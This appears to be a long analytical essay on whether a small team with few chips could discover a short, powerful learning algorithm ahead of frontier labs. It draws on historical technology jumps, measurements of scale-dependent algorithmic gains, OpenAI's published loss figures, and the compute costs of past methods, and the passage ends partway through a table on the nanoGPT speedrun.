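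Christiano's argument also depends on how one defines the field. In 1900 flight was a fairly crowded field if balloons and airships count, but few people worked on heavier-than-air machines. AI is extremely crowded today, but far fewer people study brain-like learning algorithms. If a small group found such an algorithm, Christiano's supporters could say afterwards that its field had never been crowded. To use his argument as a forecast, one has to decide beforehand whether most current AI research counts as part of the search.

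### Suitcases, Bitcoin and the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes accepts that very profitable inventions are usually made soon after they become possible, but *Foom & Doom 1* lists some exceptions, including the wheeled suitcase and Bitcoin. Bernard Sadow patented his wheeled suitcase in 1972, although wheels and luggage were both ancient. Satoshi Nakamoto described Bitcoin in 2008, using cryptographic techniques that had mostly existed for a decade or more.

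Both examples show that a simple idea can go unused for years after it becomes possible. But in neither case were many well-funded experts looking for the idea, and neither idea had a large effect immediately. Bitcoin took years to become valuable, and anyone could read its code in the meantime. In May 2010, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Bitcoin is a good example of what Christiano expects in neglected fields.

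Byrnes's third example, the Riemann hypothesis, answers the argument about crowds more directly. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Byrnes pointed out in 2025 that nobody had solved it, although it was the most famous open problem in mathematics and carried a million-dollar prize. He said he didn't know whether billions of dollars of extra effort would have been enough. He meant that a long failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

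On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running several proof-checking programs on it. Alpöge did not publish a version for human readers, which would be about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge said most of the proof was probably unnecessary.

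The work took less than six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November, according to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem, then found the right setting for them in the full problem. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

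The amount of computing this took is not public. Grey Enlightenment complained in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that Alpöge had not disclosed it when he announced the proof. Two other projects give a rough idea of the scale. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents translated an existing proof into Lean, using about six billion output tokens in just under two weeks. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries the same million-dollar prize. They produced 300 billion across all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost about $6.5 million.

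The proof supports Byrnes on one point, because the solution came quickly after generations of excellent mathematicians had failed to find it. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. Partial progress was guiding Alpöge but hadn't led the forecasters to expect a solution soon. The same could happen with a learning algorithm if its early successes were on toy problems.

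The example suggests that large laboratories are more likely to make such discoveries. Alpöge was one person, but he worked for a frontier company, used a frontier model, and started from a result that a competitor had published weeks earlier. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had a draft of more than 900 pages meant to prove a broader version of the hypothesis. The Chinese news outlet 大皖新闻 reports in *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) that he had worked on it for twelve years and wanted another year to fix known gaps. His colleagues released the draft hours after Alpöge's announcement, and within eight hours somebody had used AI to find an error in it.

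The proof is also very long. A much shorter one may exist, and Alpöge expects huge simplifications, but he and Claude found the long one first. Similarly, even if a 10,000-line program would be enough for AGI, a company with plenty of computing power might first reach the same abilities through a much longer and messier one.

Yudkowsky thinks the methods that proved the hypothesis will make AI good at anything whose results can be definitively tested, including AI research. Williams thinks they may not generalise far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding. A learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, because researchers have to train it to find out how good it is, whereas Lean can check a proof with little compute and near certainty. If AI does speed up the search for learning algorithms, small teams can rent the public models, but the companies that make them also have unreleased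 ones.

### A simple model of who finds it first

Suppose every researcher has the same small chance of finding the program each day. A group's chance of finding it first is then its share of the total effort:

chance of being first = group's effort ÷ everyone's effort

Suppose a field has 50,000 people, each equally likely to find the short program first. A particular team of ten then has a 0.02% chance of finding it first. If 15,000 of those people work in 1,500 teams of ten, there is a 30% chance that one of these teams gets there first. An investor who chooses one team will almost certainly pick the wrong one. A government worried about unknown teams has to consider all 1,500, so the low odds for each team should not reassure it.

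The result depends on what counts as relevant work. If Byrnes is right, most research on language models does not help to find the program. Suppose 5% of the people in small teams and 1% of those in large organisations are looking in the right place. That makes 750 people against 350, and the small teams' chance rises to 68%. If better tools and more computing made each researcher at a large organisation ten times as productive, that chance would fall to 18%. With the small teams' original 30% share of the work, it would be 4%. These percentages are illustrations, because nobody has measured either the relevant effort or the productivity gap. They also assume that the program exists.

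The model also implies that a program that is very hard to find would give its finder a long lead, which supports the case that a small team could produce a sudden jump. Suppose the whole field would take ten years on average to find the program, and a team of ten finds it first and keeps it secret. The other 49,990 people would keep searching almost as fast as before. If their chance of success is the same every year, they would need about another ten years on average.

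In practice the lead would probably be shorter, because discoveries become easier as their prerequisites fall into place. Several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a neural network's weights, between about 1970 and the mid-1980s. Rivals also search harder once they suspect that something works. By its own account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI began its effort on the famous Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026 after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about work by Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI's agents had a solution by 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The rumour was enough for a company with a great deal of computing to announce a solution first, so a small AI team would have to keep even rumours of its work from spreading.

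### How often has technology jumped?

Christiano and Byrnes both think sudden breakthroughs are rare. In 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported on their attempt to count such jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the length of the longest bridge and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they might contain a jump, so jumps are probably more common in their sample than in technology in general.

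They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. They called it large if that came to at least a century, and robust if it did not depend on a doubtful reading of the data. Ten events met both conditions:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in ancient Egypt (height of structures);
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (ship size);
- the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, as two separate events (speed of sending a message across the ocean);
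- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of 1918 (altitude reached by a man-made object);
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919 (speed of crossing);
- the George Washington Bridge (length of span);
- the first nuclear weapons (explosive power per kilogram);
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile (speed of delivering a weapon);
- a ceramic superconductor found in 1987 (temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance).

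Large jumps do happen, but ten is few for 37 trends, many of which cover a long period. The figures don't translate directly into a probability for AI, because the size of a jump in years depends on how fast the trend was moving before. The George Washington Bridge had a span a little less than twice the previous record. If record spans had been growing by half a percent a year, that would be a jump of more than 120 years. If AI methods improve twofold every year, the same gain would be a jump of less than one year, and a hundred-year jump would require a 10³⁰-fold improvement. A jump in AI could therefore be far too small for Grace's list and still put one group dangerously far ahead.

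Most of the ten came from states, armies or large companies. The superconductor is the closest match to what Byrnes expects. The record temperature for superconductivity had stayed at about 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory, raised it to about 35 by trying ceramics, which most of the field had overlooked. Early the next year, small university groups in Texas and Alabama reached 93 with a related material. A few people had found a simple recipe in a neglected part of a well-established field. They did not stay ahead for long, because the recipe was so easy to follow that laboratories around the world were making the material within weeks.

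Nuclear weapons made a much larger jump. AI Impacts estimates that they increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The physics has the kind of threshold Yudkowsky means when he says that small changes can have enormous effects. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. If each atom splits 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, but if each splits 1.001, it grows about 20,000-fold in ten thousand rounds.

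The central idea behind the atomic bomb, a nuclear chain reaction, was also short and came from one person, Leo Szilard, in 1933. But the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion at the time, mostly for factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, with a reactor that produced half a watt. The first bomb exploded two and a half years later, after the factories had made enough material.

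A team that found a powerful learning algorithm would not have to build chip factories first, because companies have already made millions of AI chips and rent many of them out. But if Greenblatt is right that the first working version would be very inefficient, a small team could find the algorithm and still be unable to afford enough chips to produce a sudden capability jump.

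## How much have new algorithms gained, and at what scale?

An algorithm can save some developers much more computing than others. A small team needs a method efficient enough for a few dozen chips, but if the method's advantage grows with the size of the computer, large companies will gain more from it than the team that discovered it. Language models are the best place to look for this effect because researchers have measured how they improve over a very wide range of compute.

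### How to measure a gain

Researchers compare training methods by *loss*, the average error a trained model makes when it predicts text it has not seen before. Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can always guess the next word, so there is a floor that no method gets below. Above that floor, loss falls in a regular way as training compute, C, increases. For an old method and a new one, the usual formulas are

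old method: loss above the floor = a × C^(−α)

new method: loss above the floor = b × C^(−β)

The numbers a, b, α and β come from experiments. The exponents α and β determine how much a developer gains from more compute. Ten times more compute removes about 14% of the loss above the floor if the exponent is 0.067, and about 19% if it is 0.093.

Suppose someone trains a model by the old method with compute C. If f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale, the new method can match the model with compute C/f(C). Setting the two losses equal gives

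a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out of the formula and the gain is *scale-independent*, meaning it is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with C and is *scale-dependent*. The new method may do worse than the old one on a small computer and far better on a large one.

People also quote the gain in the other direction, as how many times as much compute the old method would need to match a model trained with the new one. If C is now the new method's compute, this ratio is (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1). It comes from the same two curves but grows faster with C.

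### Many small changes and one big one

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published language models that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran two sets of experiments to find out which methods were responsible, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

In one set of experiments, researchers took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

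| Component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| A newer way of marking each word's position | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relations) | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for rescaling | 1.09× |
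| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

A programmer can make most of these changes in a few lines, but their gains overlap. Four of the changes together made a 2017-style transformer 1.33 times more efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would predict 3.55 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore overstate the gain from each. Together, the scale-independent changes they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold.

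In the other set of experiments, they trained families of models at increasing sizes. One family used the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million.

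The modern transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above the floor. Improving from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 98 times more compute for an LSTM but only about 27 times more for a transformer, which increases the transformer's advantage by a factor of 3.6. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, so the later refinements did little to change how transformers respond to scale.

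The researchers identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide additional compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into bigger models. With ten times more compute, a developer following their rule would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team used a model named Chinchilla to show that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly threefold each. This correction changes two numbers in the code. It makes little difference at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but the gain grows with compute.

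Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change since the LSTM | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Dividing the budget as Chinchilla did | 3.7× |
| Scale-independent changes, including an outside estimate for mixture-of-experts | 2.6× |
| All of them together | about 3,360× |

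(A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many parts for each token, which saves arithmetic.) The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total if every doubling counts equally. But at a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of improving chips would bring at the traditional pace.

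These totals are much less certain than the small-scale measurements. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures describe training runs about 60,000 times bigger than that. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curves held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs carefully, and better settings might bring them closer to transformers. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, all methods since 2023, and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. They do provide fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, since it more than tripled within the range they tested.

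They also show that an annual rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year on an ever larger computer. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all after the initial twofold gain when measured against an ordinary transformer.

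### Who gains most from a short change?

The move to transformers is a good historical model for the discovery a small team might make. Its core fits into a few hundred lines of code, and it produced a far larger gain than all the refinements that followed. Thirty H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. On the figures above, a well-proportioned transformer trained with that much compute matches an LSTM trained with about 1,300 times as much. So if everyone else were still using LSTMs, a team that knew how to build and scale a transformer could use 30 chips to match a company running 39,000 for the same two weeks.

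That would be an extraordinary result for thirty chips, but a company with a hundred thousand chips would still be ahead, and it would pull much further ahead if it learned the method. The company has about 3,300 times the team's compute, and with exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, its gain from the method would be about 23 times larger than the team's. Measured by the compute the old method would need to match each result, the company's lead would grow from 3,300-fold to about 77,000-fold. A short change to the code can therefore help everyone while helping the owner of the largest computer most, whereas a method with the same gain at every scale would leave the lead at 3,300-fold.

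The dependence on scale may be stronger than these experiments suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which quotes larger totals from an earlier version of the MIT work, points out that mixture-of-experts is probably not scale-independent. Of two later papers it cites, one found a sevenfold gain over ordinary transformers at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both papers found that the gain grows with compute. The gain from reinforcement learning may also grow with compute, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has cleanly measured a compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning.

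However, scale dependence may reflect what researchers were looking for more than it reflects algorithms in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that the bias towards large computers exists only because the field was scaling up. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A method that worked well in small runs but lost its advantage in large ones was of little use to a company planning a larger run the next year, so it was unlikely to become famous. A team that expected to have thirty chips for years would choose methods by how well they worked at that scale.

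Some methods do favour small computers, and careful selection of training data seems to be one. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in data with improvements in models. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The 3.7 leaves out the largest algorithmic change, the introduction of the transformer, because their starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer.

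Patel and Han suspect that better text helps large models less, because they have room to absorb poor material as well as good. Forethought cites a paper that similarly found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. A small team could therefore still benefit from good data when its larger rivals no longer do. But a 12-fold gain is small for a group that is 3,300-fold behind, and much of the best-selected text is public.

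They also warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think it mainly made larger computers usable. Long training runs on many chips can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research went into preventing these problems. A team with thirty chips needs these solutions less and gains less from them.

A forecast for a group whose compute stays fixed can't simply extend the past rate of progress. Forethought argues that the scale-dependent view could raise or lower such a forecast. Past progress at a fixed scale was slower than people thought, which suggests slower progress in future. But if each new level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the next set could be much richer than the last. That second possibility is less promising for a small team than for a large laboratory. The small team's budget of around 10²² FLOP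 was ordinary for a notable model in 2023, so other researchers have had years to look for methods that are worthwhile at that level. However, they have looked mostly at relatives of the transformer, and Byrnes expects the important method to come from somewhere else.

### Byrnes's reading of the record

The 2018–2026 record is also evidence about how quickly people get the most out of a method once they have it. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, amount to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. His estimate allows up to threefold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes the MIT researchers examined, and another twofold for methods they missed.

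He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some methods let a model handle much longer documents, which he thinks is very important but can't quantify. Tuning code to particular chips can make a hasty first version 20 times faster, but the gain is limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Companies also pay experts to write training material and use large models to produce it for small ones. Reinforcement learning gives models abilities that are hard to describe as a saving in compute.

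As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language-model project by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's chips over seven days. Training nanochat costs about $73, for eight H100s over three hours. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, which Byrnes thinks might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
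|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

He guessed the factors and chose them to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. They are consistent with Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than models did at small scale. If the factors are right, changes to the program made training about 12 times cheaper, and chips and data accounted for the remaining 48-fold reduction.

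Greenblatt had predicted that the first working version of brain-like AI would be very inefficient and slow to improve. Byrnes thinks developers usually get close to the best a method can do fairly quickly, given their chips and data. He loosely associates this idea with Christiano, who drew the opposite conclusion about sudden jumps. If developers of language models have found less than a tenfold improvement in eight years, then the transformer never had a thousandfold inefficiency for them to remove. The same might be true of a brain-like method, and Byrnes expects its development to go even faster because it would need little training data and each experiment would be cheap.

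The answer depends heavily on where the history starts. Researchers invented the LSTM in 1997 and used it for twenty years before the transformer replaced it. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, so developers at that time had been getting far less from their chips than was possible. Byrnes can answer that the transformer was a new method rather than a better version of the old one, and that his claim covers only what happens after such a change. But that reply depends on whether the first crude brain-like AI would be the equivalent of the transformer or of the LSTM. If it were the equivalent of the LSTM, one more big discovery would still lie ahead, and whoever had the most compute would again gain the most from it. Byrnes doesn't regard the comparison with language models as strong evidence either way.

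People inside the frontier laboratories report much faster progress. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that improvements in method yielded a gain of about fourfold a year. He said companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed, then buys more and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If it later gets back to 60%, it may record a 1.5-fold improvement in method, although it has only returned to its earlier efficiency on a larger computer. Byrnes adds that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone.

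Outsiders can only test the methods they know about, so double counting can't be the whole answer. A secret algorithmic improvement that gave a tenfold gain would be missing from the MIT experiments, Patel and Han's recipes and Byrnes's list. Figures from inside a laboratory are therefore valuable, and OpenAI published some in November 2026.

### OpenAI's losses since early 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures to support a proposal for shared safety limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he says modern AI rests on something quite simple, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He thinks the many other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence this produces.

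OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The models had been through pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that usually follows. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token.

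According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The improvements look too small for the capability gains that came with them. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, so even a smooth fall in loss could bring a sudden jump in capability.

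Loss has fallen faster recently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. At the newer rate, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, as much as in five years at the earlier rate.

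Standard scaling laws instead predict that loss falls by a little less each year if compute grows by the same factor every year, because loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage. Suppose OpenAI's training compute had been growing fourfold a year, like that of other notable models. For loss to fall seven times faster with the same methods, compute would have to grow more than 16,000-fold a year, which no company could provide. So either OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing much more slowly before 2026, or its methods or data improved a great deal, or the measurement is wrong.

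There is a good case that the earlier growth was slow. In a comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, says it is widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then trained several larger models on chips it already had. The break in the line would then be one company catching up. The commenter presents this as the explanation that others must improve on, but does not claim it is definitely true.

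The pattern of the losses fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had already reached about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. So more compute could lower the loss even during the slow years, and part of the later fall may have come from matching GPT-4.5's loss with less compute.

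Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. It changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. OpenAI says its sample of unseen text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The sample is also entirely code, so putting more code into the training data could lower this loss without making the model much better at anything else.

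Loss broke from its trend, but two broad indexes of capability did not. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. A model that reasons at length before answering can get much better results than its pretraining loss suggests. This hypothesis doesn't explain what made the loss fall.

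Two earlier models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A laboratory could therefore make a large algorithmic discovery that never appears in a pretraining loss curve.

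Training compute is the most important missing number for judging whether one new algorithm could produce a sudden gain. OpenAI's chart shows when each model appeared but not how much compute it took, and Raschka said he would love to see the same data plotted against FLOP. If that plot showed loss falling sharply at a given level of compute, better methods or data must have been responsible, but if all the models lay on one curve, OpenAI had only used more compute. To separate methods from data, the company would also have to train small models with its 2025 and 2026 programs on the same text, and repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the gain grows with scale.

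Even without those comparisons, the figures show that a large laboratory can make about five years of progress on this measure in nine months. Outsiders may know little about such progress as it happens. People could use the new models during 2026, but they learned how sharply the loss had fallen only when OpenAI chose to publish it. Pachocki thinks a similarly rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If it does, OpenAI will be able to apply each advance immediately on computers thousands of times larger than a small team's.

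## Can a small team find and test a new method without a large computer?

The inventors of the transformer did not use a large computer. They worked at Google, which owned many chips, but they trained all the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight P100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips of the time. The training took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which thirty H100s could now do in about an hour.

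### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, collected figures like these for 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best openly available models when they came out, and their makers had described the training in detail. For each method, Barnett added up the compute for every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the peak speed of the hardware.

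| Method | What it does | Total arithmetic (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Builds tokens from letters that often occur together | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the weights during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | unknown |
| Transformer | Gives the model direct access to all earlier tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales the numbers inside the network by a simpler formula | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
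| FlashAttention | Moves less data between a chip and its memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Divides what training must keep in memory among many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

A single H100 has a peak speed of about 1,000 on the scale in the last column. University researchers invented four of these six methods: byte-pair encoding and RMSNorm at Edinburgh, AdamW at Freiburg, and FlashAttention mainly at Stanford. The transformer came from Google and ZeRO from Microsoft.

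Nine of the 36 methods took almost no arithmetic to develop. They perform the same calculation more efficiently, so a team can show that the result is unchanged without training a whole model. Some of them need a lot of chips at once because their purpose is to coordinate those chips. ZeRO's test hardware, for example, was about as fast as 50 H100s. A team with thirty chips could not have developed it in the same way, but would also have had little use for it.

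Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. For about half, the first published experiments used no more arithmetic than training GPT-2, which took on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly a day on thirty H100s. About half used no more hardware than eight H100s. So a small team could have run the first published experiments for a large share of the methods in a modern language model.

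Barnett counted only the compute used in the published experiments. This leaves out failed attempts that never reached a paper, the earlier research that each method built on, and later tests of whether it still helped at large scale. Closed laboratories may also have secret methods that took far more compute to develop.

Counting failed attempts probably doesn't change the conclusion for the methods that needed the least compute. If the transformer's unpublished experiments had used a hundred times as much compute as the published ones, the total of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would still take thirty H100s less than a week. With the same multiplier, FlashAttention's experiments would take those chips more than two months. Earlier public research matters less to a small team's budget because the team can read it for free. Testing at large scale is the most serious omission, because a small team can't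 do it on its own chips.

The cost of developing a new method is also rising. Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year (plausible range 1.9 to 3.4), excluding methods that took almost no compute. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a typical method nearly doubled annually. If the trend continued to 2028, the median method would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. Thirty H100s would take about three years to do that much computation.

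Two explanations fit this trend, with opposite implications for a small team. Researchers may have used up the ideas they could test with little compute, or they may have run bigger experiments simply because their employers had bought bigger computers. Barnett notes that researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps turn to different kinds of method.

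### Recognising a good method in a small test

A small experiment is useful only if it shows whether the method works, and a method that works better at larger scale can look useless in a small run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

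If the gain in that example follows a power law, it grows by about 29% with every tenfold increase in compute. Working backwards gives the gains a small team would see:

| Training run (FLOP) | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.66× |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.85× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1× |
| 10²¹ | 1.4× |
| 10²⁵ | 4× |

A team that tested the method only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would conclude that it made training less efficient and would probably drop it. At 10²⁰ FLOP the gain would be hard to see, because with the scaling exponent of 0.093 that the MIT experiments found for transformers, a 1.1-fold gain lowers the loss above the floor by less than 1%. The team would have to train several models from different random starting points to be sure the difference wasn't luck.

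A small team can get around this by testing at several sizes and looking at the trend instead of any single result. Thirty H100s can complete a run of 10²¹ FLOP in a little over a day, so a patient team could produce the first four rows of the table and see that the gain was growing. But it would then have to assume that the trend continues for another factor of 10,000. Kaplan's rule also came from a trend across many small models, and DeepMind's Chinchilla team trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion weights, to correct it.

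The transformer was much easier to recognise. It beat the best existing translation systems while running on eight chips, and in the MIT experiments it was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at the small end of the range. A method can therefore gain from scale and still look impressive in a small test. A small team is most likely to overlook a method that starts out worse than what it will replace, as Ryan Greenblatt expects brain-like AI to do. If the first version wasted 99.9% of its compute, the team would learn from two weeks on thirty H100s only what an efficient version could do with about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

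A team that believed in its method could rent more chips for one decisive test. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes nearly 800,000 H100-hours, or about $2.3 million at $3 an hour. Keen's $20 million would have covered eight such runs. Most small groups have far less money and would have to persuade an investor or a larger laboratory to pay. They would probably have to explain what they had found, which would put their lead at risk before they had gained anything.

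### A research contest on eight chips

A public contest shows what people can discover on fixed hardware. In the nanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in May 2024, contestants compete to train a small language model fastest on eight H100s. The name comes from a compact training program by Karpathy. The starting design is that of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not seen. Contestants may change almost anything else about the program.

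The first version took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Each record comes with its code and usually an explanation, so outsiders can work out where the gains came from. A researcher sorted all 77 in two ways with the help of an AI coding tool.

| Where the idea came from | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
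| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× |

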